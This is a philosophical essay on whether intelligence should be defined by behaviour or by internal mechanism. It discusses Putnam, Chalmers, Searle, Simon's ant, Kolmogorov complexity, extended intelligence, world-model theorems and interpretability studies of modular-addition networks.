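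A child could solve this by checking whether the shapes match, whether the faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If she works this way, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down, but she should fail if she has only memorised which arrangements of faces earn a "yes". Describing her three comparisons leaves out her neurons but predicts more than a list of her past answers would. Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that finding such steps inside a language model helps to predict how it will handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

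A behaviourist can reply that coping with arrows is behaviour too, so a grain chosen in this way follows the child's dispositions. That is fair, but the description is still not behavioural, because the three comparisons are causes of what she does. A different difficulty comes from Geiger and colleagues, who hold that a good explanation depends on what people want to predict, and who expect the right kind of description to differ between biological and artificial systems. Scientists can work with that, but it is awkward for a definition meant to determine whether an octopus and a language model share a single property.

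The mechanist can also give up on a single description and define intelligence by a family of mechanisms. Many card players sort their hands by picking up one card at a time and slotting it into place. This method, called insertion sort, does not fit the description that covers quicksort and mergesort, but the mechanist could add it to the family. When somebody invents another method, the mechanist has to decide whether it belongs. If it only has to sort well, the family is defined by behaviour. A definition by mechanism requires the methods to work in similar ways. These three do, since they all use the results of earlier comparisons to avoid trying most of the possible orderings. Newell and Simon thought something similar about intelligent search.

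The safest definition names only the processes that do not count as intelligence, as Block in effect does with lookup. None of Barack and Jaegle's examples refutes this definition, because unusual brains, animals and neural networks do not answer everything from a stored list. But it reveals very little about what intelligence is, and its defenders still need a reason for each exclusion. A definition that described mechanisms at an intermediate level of detail would be far more informative, if researchers could find one that fits every system they have good reason to call intelligent.

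### The danger that everything computes

Even a well-chosen algorithm would be useless in a definition if every object ran it. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. Chalmers reconstructs the argument using a rock and an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B.

Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because signals from its changing surroundings keep affecting it. We can therefore give the rock's condition in each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 its own name, from s1 to s7. We then define a new physical state, a, as "s1, s3, s5 or s7", and another, b, as "s2, s4 or s6".

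| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's condition | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| New name | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Automaton's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock has now gone through the same sequence as the automaton. Different groupings would match it to any other sequence. In 1990, the philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that under the right interpretation his wall is running the word processor WordStar.

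A rock cannot answer questions, so Putnam made a more limited claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He argued that any system whose inputs and outputs match such an automaton's implements it, whatever goes on inside the system. If he is right, two systems that behave alike implement all the same automata, and no definition of intelligence in terms of automata could rank one above the other. Putnam concluded that functionalism "would imply behaviorism".

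### What it takes to run a program

Chalmers answers that Putnam's rock matches only what the automaton did on one occasion. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go into state b whenever it was in state a, however it got there. The rock fails this test, because a slightly different breeze might have sent it into another state. A real implementation must also have the state transitions that the automaton didn't use on that occasion. A computer running WordStar would have printed a different letter if you had pressed a different key, and nothing in the wall corresponds to that. Chalmers makes the same point about a videotape of his life, which could go through the right sequence of states but would not be a cognitive system.

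He then shows that this requirement is still too weak. Take the machine that outputs 0 for every number, and add a device that records every input and a dial with many settings. Each possible history of inputs now leaves the machine in a different physical state, so we can label each state with whatever the prime-testing automaton would be doing after that history. Under this labelling, every required statement of the form "if it were in this state, it would go into that one" is true. By this requirement, the machine therefore implements the prime tester, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

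Chalmers's remedy is to describe programs by states that have parts. A prime tester might keep the number in one place, the divisor it is trying in another and the remainder in a third. To run this program, a system needs a separate physical region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. If you changed only the divisor, the remainder should change to match. A record of past inputs lacks separate regions that affect one another in this way.

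One could still fake it by making every part record the previous state of every other part. But with three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long. No real system could do this. Chalmers concedes that such a fake would satisfy his definition, and he doesn't settle what extra condition would exclude it. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, because ordinary computers move data around their memory.

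This is a good answer for real systems. It implies that a lookup machine does not run a person's program just by giving the same replies, so Block's argument can rely on a fact about mechanism. The answer is less complete for arguments based on merely possible machines, such as Block's, because the remaining fakes are possible in the same sense.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies that over a limited period every open system still goes through the sequence of states that an automaton actually passes through in a run. He is arguing against the view that psychological states are states of a computer program. His reply may have force against a theory of experience, because it is strange that what you feel now should depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. It has much less force against a theory of intelligence, because most people take intelligence to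 include being able to cope if things had gone differently.

### The same problem in neural networks

A version of Putnam's problem has since appeared in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute. Researchers in this field often say that a network runs an algorithm if they can find a map from its internal activity to the algorithm's variables. They test the map by altering the activity and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. For example, the network must give the right outputs and be large enough for the algorithm to fit.

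They also ran experiments on a task in which a language model has to identify the indirect object of a sentence, and they found maps that passed every test even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

A small circuit described by Geiger and colleagues shows how a map can find something that the system never computes. The circuit does the task with two pairs. It checks whether the shapes match, and separately works out the final answer directly from all four items. No part of it checks whether the faces match, but that can be worked out from the final answer and the result of the shape check. A map can therefore label the combination of those two results "the faces match", and the circuit then seems to make all three comparisons.

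The problem disappears if researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the network's activity but not rearrange it arbitrarily. Simple maps are often enough. For example, a rotation revealed the three comparisons in a network trained on the task with two pairs. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps became sufficient as language models learned the indirect-object task. This suggests that a trained network contains structure that a random one lacks. The evidence for symbols in language models is also fairly safe from this objection, because the formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted uses a linear map.

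However, some small networks store information in ways that no linear map reveals, so allowing only linear maps could miss algorithms that a network runs. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. The mechanist therefore has to choose a limit on the map's complexity as well as a level of detail for the algorithm.

### Brock's restriction to useful processes

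Brock defines computation so broadly that his account is especially at risk of implying that everything computes. He counts only processes that serve an agent, which excludes Putnam's rock unless it is built into a robot. But this restriction determines only which processes compute, not what they compute. A foot that adapts to uneven ground serves the walker, but Putnam could still relabel its states so that it seemed to be testing for primes. Brock therefore also needs a condition like Chalmers's.

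Zenil proposes another way to stop the word "computation" from covering everything. He measures how programmable a system is, meaning how much its behaviour changes when its input changes, and estimates this by compressing records of what it does. If intelligence is a kind of computation, and a system's behaviour determines whether it computes, then a definition of intelligence by its mechanisms still depends on behaviour. But it would depend on the behaviour of the system's parts as well as the whole, and Block already accepts behaviourism about basic parts such as AND gates.

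### Searle's Chinese room

Barack and Jaegle think that mechanisms depend too much on particular systems to define intelligence, whereas Searle objects that programs do not depend enough on what runs them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, going only by their shapes. He does not know that one batch is a story and another contains questions about it.

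The story might be about a man who storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger is burnt, and the question might be whether he ate it. Searle follows the rules and hands back the Chinese for "no". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks.

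Searle's argument goes further than Block's. Block objects to one sort of program and thinks that a machine with richer processing could be intelligent, but Searle's argument applies however sophisticated the rules are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his target as functionalism, which holds that it makes no difference whether neurons or transistors play the relevant roles.

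The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and since he still would not understand Chinese, he thinks that nothing in the system could. He adds that if the system understood, we might have to say that his stomach does too, since it can also be described as processing information.

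Searle's response is weaker than it looks, because a process inside a man can have an ability that the man lacks. Suppose a clerk memorises the coded instructions of a chess program and carries them out without knowing that they concern a game. The process he carries out can beat chess players, even though he cannot play chess himself. Chalmers compares the room to a computer that runs two programs at once. The man's brain has one causal organisation, and the symbols he manipulates have another. Chalmers's account also handles the example of the stomach, which almost certainly lacks the causal structure of a program for answering questions in Chinese.

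Harnad accepts that a second mind in Searle's head is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. If we taught someone to solve quadratic equations by rote, we would not suppose that somebody else in their head understood the equations. He thinks Searle's argument works only because a program is supposed to have the same mental effects whatever runs it, which lets Searle run it himself and report that he understands nothing. Nobody can take over the work of a camera or a soft finger in this way. On Harnad's reading, the argument therefore does not apply to definitions that include the body's contribution, as Brock's does. Searle disagrees and imagines a robot whose camera sends him more Chinese symbols, but he would then be doing only the part of the robot's work that comes after the camera.

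The argument is also about understanding, which may not be the same as intelligence. The clerk plays good chess whether or not anything in the room understands it. Someone who defines intelligence as a way of solving problems could accept everything Searle says about Chinese. Newell and Simon cannot give this reply because, as Searle notes, they claimed that computers understand in exactly the sense that people do.

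Searle thinks the substrate matters because brains produce understanding through their chemistry and structure. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes that copies every connection in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes give the right answers, but in his view they are "the wrong kind of stuff", and copying the brain's pattern of activity in them doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't make anyone wet. This comparison assumes the point in dispute, that thinking is like a storm, which a simulation doesn't produce, rather than like a calculation, which a simulation carries out.

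Even Searle allows that minds could be made of something other than neurons. He holds that anything with a mind must have "causal powers equal to those of the brain", but Martians made of different stuff might have them. He compares asking whether they do to asking whether a substance with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Biologists can answer the photosynthesis question because they know what photosynthesis produces and can test for it. Searle does not say what to test for in a Martian, apart from behaviour, which he thinks is not enough.

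## The argument from changing environments

Intelligent systems may differ in mechanism, but even a single system behaves differently when its surroundings change. Someone who walks to work takes another route when the river floods, but the same brain chooses both routes. Brock bases his main argument for defining intelligence by mechanism on this contrast. He writes that behaviour can vary "without limit" as the environment changes, whereas the mechanism that produces it lies within the agent. He therefore expects the mechanism to be much easier to characterise.

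Barack and Jaegle also start from the fact that an agent that succeeds in one environment may fail in another, but they reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that intelligence belongs to the agent and its environment together.

### Simon's ant

Brock's argument has a well-known forerunner in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of Herbert Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to exchange information with another ant. A sketch of its path is irregular and hard to describe. Someone who saw it might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope, or for a student's search for a proof in geometry.

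The ant has only a rough sense of where home is, and it deals with each obstacle as it meets it. Simon concludes that the complexity of its path is in the surface of the beach. Another small creature with the same home, or a machine with a few simple rules such as going round anything it cannot climb, might follow much the same path. His hypothesis is that an ant, "viewed as a behaving system", is quite simple, and that the complexity of its behaviour over time largely reflects its environment. He proposes the same hypothesis about people.

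If Simon is right, a path contains information about where an agent made it. In *Simon's Anthill*, Feldman, Dant and Lutters (2018) reverse his parable, pointing out that one can infer the beach from the ant's path and rules. They are developing software that combines the paths of many agents, so far simulated ones, into maps of what a population believes.

Simon meant his hypothesis to be tested, and experiments with real ants illustrate part of it. Ryabko and Reznikova (2009) describe such experiments in *The use of ideas of Information Theory for studying "language" and intelligence*. They put syrup at the end of one route through a branching maze, choosing the route by tossing a coin at each fork. They placed a scout ant at the syrup and let it return to its nestmates. While the scout was touching antennae with the other ants, the researchers replaced the maze with an identical one, so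 that no scent remained. They then kept the scout away while the others searched.

The scouts took about 90 seconds to pass on a route of six turns in the same direction. They took 130 to 135 seconds when the turns alternated, and 180 to 220 seconds when the turns followed no pattern. Ryabko and Reznikova infer that ants compress regular routes. The researchers tested some routes only five times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences fit the idea that the maze determined how much information a scout had to pass on.

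Rats in a guessing game also behaved more simply when their opponent was simpler. A rat chose one of two holes and got a reward if a computer program had predicted the other. In *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015) reanalysed the records of games against three programs of increasing skill. Against the weakest program, rats settled on simple patterns such as left, left, right. Against the strongest, which they could not outwit, their choices looked random.

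Fruit flies provide a better test of whether the environment is the main source of complexity, because researchers can remove almost everything from a fly's surroundings. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tethered flies inside a blank white cylinder and measured their attempts to turn. If the turns had come from random noise, the intervals between them should have resembled those between a Geiger counter's clicks. They didn't, and the order of the intervals had a pattern that disappeared when the researchers shuffled them. The flies were therefore producing structured behaviour without any outside cue.

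This limits Simon's claim about where complexity comes from, but it doesn't show that a fly follows complicated rules. Maye and colleagues attribute the pattern to brain circuits with unstable dynamics, in which small differences grow into large ones. Such dynamics can produce very irregular behaviour from a short set of rules.

Simon's hypothesis is also about one level of description. He accepts that ants are complex at the level of cells and molecules, but thinks these details may hardly matter to how an ant gets across a beach. A full description of an ant's cells would be far longer than a description of its path. So even if a mechanism is limited to the agent's body, as Brock observes, it is simple only if we can leave out most of what is in the body.

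### A test with a thousand forks

Brock suggests Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, as a possible way to compare an agent's program with its behaviour, but he does not carry out the comparison. The worked example below is neither his nor Simon's, and it supports only part of Brock's argument.

Suppose an agent has to get through a course of 1,000 forks. At each fork, a coin toss has decided which branch is open and which is blocked. The agent follows the rule "take the open branch", which takes about 100 bits to write as a program. Its trajectory is a list of 1,000 lefts and rights that matches the coin tosses.

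Such a list nearly always takes about 1,000 bits to describe. There are 2^1000 possible lists but fewer than 2^981 programs of 980 bits or fewer, so fewer than one list in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the list. On a second random course, the agent would follow the same rule but produce another trajectory of about 1,000 bits.

| What one describes | Bits needed |
|---|---|
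| The agent's rule | About 100 |
| Its trajectory on one random course | About 1,000 |
| Its trajectories on ten random courses | About 10,000 |
| Its trajectory on a course where left is always open | Perhaps 50 |
| What it would do on every possible course | At most about 100, plus a constant |

The first three rows support Simon and Brock. The trajectory is complex because the course is, as the following relation makes clear:

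K(trajectory) ≤ K(agent) + K(environment) + c

K is Kolmogorov complexity, and c is the length of the instructions for running the agent in the environment. Descriptions of the agent and the environment, together with these instructions, are enough to compute the trajectory, so its complexity cannot exceed the right-hand side. In this example, the course contributes about 1,000 of those bits and the agent 100. The fourth row shows that a trajectory can also be simpler than the rule that produces it if the environment is very regular.

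A policy, the complete rule for what an agent would do in every situation, behaves quite differently. The mechanism already determines what the agent would do, so a description of the mechanism also serves as a program for the policy:

K(policy) ≤ K(mechanism) + c

Here c is the length of the instructions for working out an agent's behaviour from a description of its mechanism. For a soft robotic finger, these instructions would include the laws of mechanics, but they would be the same for every such agent. If part of the mechanism is random, the policy gives the probability of each action instead of a single action.

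A policy can be simpler than one of its trajectories, even though it covers all of them. A written list of what the agent would do on all 2^1000 courses would be enormous, but a short program could print it by going through the courses in order and applying the rule to each. A single trajectory needs more bits because its description has to specify which course the agent was on.

A policy is never much harder to describe than the mechanism that produces it, and it may be far easier. For example, a machine that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result has a complicated mechanism, but its policy is "always output 0".

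Brock's argument therefore works only against definitions that use trajectories, not dispositions. This is a serious limitation, because few behaviourists define intelligence by trajectories. Block's improved version of behaviourism uses what a system would do under suitable conditions, and Legg and Hutter's formula uses the agent's policy. Brock himself compares the agent's program with the behaviour it is "capable of producing", which is a disposition.

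If he measured complexity by, say, the number of different things an agent can do, behaviour would be much more complex than the mechanism. But that number is a poor measure of how hard the behaviour is to characterise, because the description "takes the open branch" covers everything the agent can do.

A definition of intelligence need not describe any agent's policy. Brock says that existing definitions list characteristics of intelligent behaviour. Such a list can stay short however much the behaviour varies. Coelho Mollo's list of four features (general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive) does not grow when someone discovers a new environment, and Legg and Hutter's formula fits on one line although it covers infinitely many environments.

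### What looking inside still adds

The comparison concerns the length of the shortest description, not how easy it is to find. That length can't be calculated exactly, and estimates of it are unreliable for short sequences. Zenil and colleagues estimated the complexity of the ants' routes from how often very small programs printed them. The estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the time scouts took to pass the routes on. But left-right-left-right-left-right and right-left-right-right-right-left got the same estimate, although scouts took about 50 seconds longer to pass on the second route.

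An observer also has to infer the policy from trajectories alone. If an agent takes the open branch at twenty forks in a row, it probably isn't guessing, since a guesser would manage that only about once in a million attempts. But it might follow a different rule after the thousandth fork, just as a sorting program might fail on lists of more than fifty numbers. Someone who read the agent's program would see whether it contained such a rule.

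This is a good reason to study mechanisms, and it may be the most useful part of Brock's argument. It supports using the mechanism as evidence of what an agent would do, and a behaviourist can accept that. Which method is easier also depends on the agent. Engineers can read the program of a simple robot in minutes, but nobody can yet do the same for an octopus.

For large AI models, even the comparison with trajectories can count against Brock's argument. A conversation of 10,000 words takes up less than a million bits, so a model with a trillion 16-bit weights is more than ten million times larger than the record of that conversation. The model's policy might have a much shorter description than its weights, but researchers would have to find that description.

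### Short descriptions with nothing in common

Even if researchers found a short description of each intelligent system's mechanism, the group of mechanisms might not be simple to define. Brock would still need something that the mechanisms share, because a definition has to say what makes all of them intelligent.

For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, and each takes at most about ten bits to write down. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each string belongs to a group. Every member still has a short description, but because the members have nothing in common except being in the group, specifying the group takes about 1,024 bits, one for each toss.

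Intelligent mechanisms are unlikely to be a random collection, since evolution and engineers have selected them for what they can do. But mechanisms selected for the same effect may work in different ways. One agent might get through the forks by looking for the open branch, another by trying the left branch and turning back if it is blocked, and a third by following a scent. Each of these rules is short, but the simplest thing the agents share may be that they reach the end of the course, which is a fact about their behaviour.

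Brock allows for this possibility when he says that intelligence may never turn out to be a sharply defined set of computations. His argument from changing environments does not make it less likely. Evidence that the same principles recur in cockatoos, robots and fish schools would support his view much more than further evidence that behaviour varies.

### The thesis of extended intelligence

Barack and Jaegle, who also argue that no mechanism can define intelligence, take the variation in behaviour to show that an agent is not intelligent by itself. In their view, intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks, which an agent has only in a context that may include its physical environment, its tools and other agents. They call this the thesis of extended intelligence.

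They explain it with a battery, a copper wire and a socket. Connected in the right way, the three will light any working bulb that someone screws in. No part can do this alone. The battery only drives a current through whatever wires are attached to it, the wire conducts current but needs a source, and the socket passes on current only if it receives some. No pair of the parts can do it either, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole system and not to any of its parts.

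Barack and Jaegle turn this into a test. If the supposed owner of a disposition fails to show it under the right conditions, and nobody has added, removed or altered anything, then somebody has misidentified the owner. They apply the test to three men with Alzheimer's disease, in an example adapted from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers:

- Otto wants to walk from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum. He turns at random and avoids the river, and because the streets form a grid, he eventually arrives.
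- Notto makes the same sort of journey with a notebook that tells him the way, so he gets there much sooner.
- Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods and cannot find his way back to his car.

Otto and Wotto have the same difficulty with memory, and neither has any aids, so Barack and Jaegle attribute the difference between them to the street grid. They conclude that the system that navigates is Otto in Manhattan in the first case, and the man, the notebook and the city in Notto's.

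They draw three further conclusions. The first is that intelligence depends on context. They compare Fred, a Stone Age craftsman who has spent years learning to make superb axes, with George, who in the year 3000 makes much better tools by pushing buttons on a machine. George produces more, but Fred has mastered a harder craft, and either might do badly in the other's world. The second is that intelligence is specific to a task, since a mathematics exam with a calculator requires different skills from the same exam without one. The third is that intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that no scale ranks agents independently of their contexts. In their view, an IQ test measures only how well someone does on such tests in settings like a classroom.

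Barack and Jaegle even say that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the strict sense. They mean that even if engineers built a machine that outperformed people at everything people now do, its success would belong to the machine together with the technology and culture around it, and people would by then be in a different context too. No new achievement by an AI system could refute this claim, because it concerns what gets the credit for the achievement.

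### Putting the context into the condition

The bulb example offers a good reply to the thesis. Without a bulb there is no light, so the bulb is as necessary as the wire. Yet Barack and Jaegle leave it out of the system and put it into the condition: if someone screwed in a bulb, the system would light it. One can treat Manhattan the same way. If Otto were in a city with a regular grid, he would eventually reach the museum. This is true even while he is lost in the woods, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry.

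Barack and Jaegle see a version of this problem. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks carbon dioxide in the air is part of the plant. They propose to exclude from the intelligent system anything an agent needs for many different types of task. Otto needs oxygen for tennis and arithmetic as well as navigation, so their proposal excludes oxygen but includes the street grid.

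Otto is also present in all these tasks, so their rule seems to leave him out too. They answer that the question presupposes an agent, and they admit that their conditions may not settle every case. They would also accept calling the whole combination "the agent". So the dispute seems partly about where to draw a line that the facts don't determine.

Part of an agent stays the same when it moves to a new environment. A battery drives a current through one circuit and none through another, but a fresh battery will do better than a nearly flat one of the same type in any given circuit, so one can compare the two without choosing a circuit. Barack and Jaegle's own minimal definition of an agent includes its policy, which covers what the agent would do in Manhattan and in the woods. A behaviourist can treat the policy as the stable part that belongs to the agent, and Brock can treat the mechanism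 in the same way.

Others would average an agent's performance over many environments, as Legg and Hutter do. Barack and Jaegle reply that doing well on such an average is just another particular task. Somebody also has to choose how much each environment counts, and that choice can change which agent ranks higher. If one agent scores 1 on a first test and 0 on a second, while another scores 0.5 on both, the first agent wins by 0.6 to 0.5 when the first test counts for 60%, but loses by 0.4 to 0.5 when it counts for 40%.

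This shows that some comparisons depend on the weights, but not that all agents are incommensurable. An agent that does better than another in every environment ranks higher whatever the weights. Barack and Jaegle's conclusion is more moderate than their word "incommensurable" suggests, since they accept comparisons on single tasks and agree that agents might satisfy some criterion without forming a single ranking.

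Experiments can partly answer whether real agents keep their rank when the environment changes, and the guessing rats offer a little evidence. Zenil and colleagues ranked twelve rats against each of the three programs and found no significant correlation between the rankings. They suggest that, for these animals and this experiment, intelligence "can only be defined by task or environment", which is close to what Barack and Jaegle say.

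The result is weak support, however. A test on twelve animals could easily miss a moderate correlation. The rats were ranked by how far the complexity of their choices diverged from that of their opponent's choices, and Zenil and colleagues say this measure mixes two ways of winning, learning fast and saving effort. They also write that each program faced twelve "fresh individuals", but elsewhere they follow a single numbered rat through all three games. If the rats were different each time, comparing the rankings could not show whether a rat keeps its place.

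### Where the agent ends

Both uses of changing environments depend on a boundary between the agent and everything else. Simon counts most of what a person remembers as part of the environment to which the person adapts, which makes it much easier to say that people are simple. On this view, a doctor's knowledge of thousands of diseases is part of the environment, leaving only a few basic features of how people think as part of the doctor.

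Simon counts learned knowledge as part of the environment because people acquire it from outside, as the scout ant acquired its route from the maze. But the knowledge affects what they do next through processes inside their heads. If it counts as environment, "the mechanism is simple" means only that what remains without the learned knowledge is simple. Removing what was learned from a language model would leave very little, because training sets nearly all of its weights. *Lifeworld Analysis* makes the related complaint that Newell and Simon's early work on problem solving blurred the difference between agent and world by reducing the environment to the series of choices that a problem presents.

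Brock has the reverse difficulty. His simplicity argument works only if the mechanism stays within the agent, but he also says that the computation that constitutes intelligence takes place in both the agent and the environment. When someone draws a circle in sand with a rope and a stick, the rope does part of the computation. If the rope is part of the mechanism, the mechanism changes when the person uses a compass instead, so it can vary with the environment much as behaviour does.

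He could reply that the mechanism of intelligence stays inside the agent and includes the ability to use whatever is around. This would preserve the simplicity argument, but the rope would then be something that intelligence uses, and shared computation would no longer be part of intelligence. If he counts the rope as part of the mechanism, he moves towards Barack and Jaegle's view that intelligence belongs partly to the surroundings. He would also have to describe those surroundings. For the agent at the forks, this means adding the 1,000 bits of the course to the 100 bits of its rule.

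## Whether behaviour and mechanism come apart in real systems

The choice between a behavioural and a mechanism definition matters most for systems that behave alike but work differently. Block's lookup machine and the person it imitates are such a pair, but nobody can build the machine. If every real system that behaves intelligently had to contain the same internal structure, both kinds of definition could pick out the same real systems and disagree only about imaginary ones. A recent theorem about world models seems to support this idea.

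### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals "must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment". By a world model they mean an estimate, for every state and action, of how probable each next state is. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
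- The agent observes the complete state and does not choose at random.
- Goals can be sequences of up to n steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and can offer alternatives joined by "or". The number n is the maximum depth.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

In the proof, an observer recovers the agent's world model from its choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of a robot's pushes and then swings shut. The observer, who doesn't know this figure, asks the robot to turn left or right and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it turned left and the door opens at most r times, or if it turned right and the door opens more than r times. A competent robot chooses the direction that makes success more likely.

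| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches from right to left when r reaches 3. The observer can infer that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time, and longer series of pushes narrow the range. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the error depends on δ as well as n:

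|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0075 for depth 10,001.

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove separately that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities. They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as they learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or cannot observe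 the complete state.

In these proofs, the observer recovers the world model from the policy alone, so a lookup table with the same policy contains the same model. In the door example, a table of eleven lines is enough, with "right" for r = 0, 1 and 2 and "left" for r = 3 to 10, plus a simple rule that the robot keeps pushing. Anyone can recover the door's probability from this table, although the table doesn't calculate a probability or predict what the door will do. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and that the agent need not use it to plan.

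"Contain" therefore has a weak meaning here. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) explains that someone who has the policy and knows that it performs well can extract a world model from it. That knowledge is essential, because *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent is not competent at the relevant goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy would count as competent. A robot that switches at r = 7 might be bad at judging this door or good at judging one that opens about 70% of the time, and one can't tell which from its policy alone.

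The theorem constrains mechanisms, because no system can be so generally competent without information about its environment. But that information can take almost any form. Brooks's robots had no central model of the room, and a capable enough robot of that kind could still hold the required information in the connections between its sensors and motors.

A table covering every goal would be too large to build, since Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially. This is a good reason to think that a real general agent is not a complete table, but it is an argument from size, like Shieber's argument about long conversations, and doesn't require the theorem.

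*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a stricter standard that does concern mechanism. A network uses a world model if its computation passes through a representation of the world. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might turn its camera image into a position on a floor plan, then work out its next movement from that position. The standard also excludes representations that follow trivially from the network's data or task. The eleven-line table would fail this standard, because no step between the question and the answer represents how often the door opens. Researchers have to examine a capable network to find out whether it meets the standard.

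### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small networks that do arithmetic seemed to provide a clear case of different mechanisms producing similar behaviour. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually learned to represent the numbers as points on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used the circles in different ways.

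The "Clock" algorithm adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

The "Pizza" algorithm finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies at 15 degrees, and doubling this gives 30, the position of 1. For 4 and 9, which also add up to 1, the midpoint is on the opposite side, at 195 degrees. Doubling this gives 390, which is equivalent to 30. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle.

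This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. No two of the networks' 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each.

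| Measurement | "Pizza" network | "Clock" network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |
| How similarly the output responds to small changes in the two inputs' representations | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| How little the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and both networks answer them all correctly, so no question could distinguish them by their answers. But each network also scores every candidate answer before picking the one with the highest score, and the last row of the table uses only these scores. Somebody who counts the scores as behaviour could tell the networks apart without looking inside them, while somebody who counts only the final answers would have to interfere with the circles or measure the effect of small internal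 changes.

Later research made the case less clear. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both networks implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the right answer is the one that all the groups favour.

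In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined their first-layer neurons in groups, one for each circle. In the groups they show from both networks, more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs lay in a flat disc, the shape that the Pizza algorithm predicts. After analysing hundreds of such circuits, they concluded that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

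The networks still differ on the measurements in the table, but researchers now describe them as two versions of one algorithm rather than as two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a larger difference in a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Its representation has the shape of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They note that flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc, and they put both shapes in one class. Anyone who defines intelligence by a particular algorithm would have to decide whether that class counts as one algorithm, which is the problem of grain again. They would also have to explain why the difference matters, since nobody has suggested that a network is more intelligent for using the disc.

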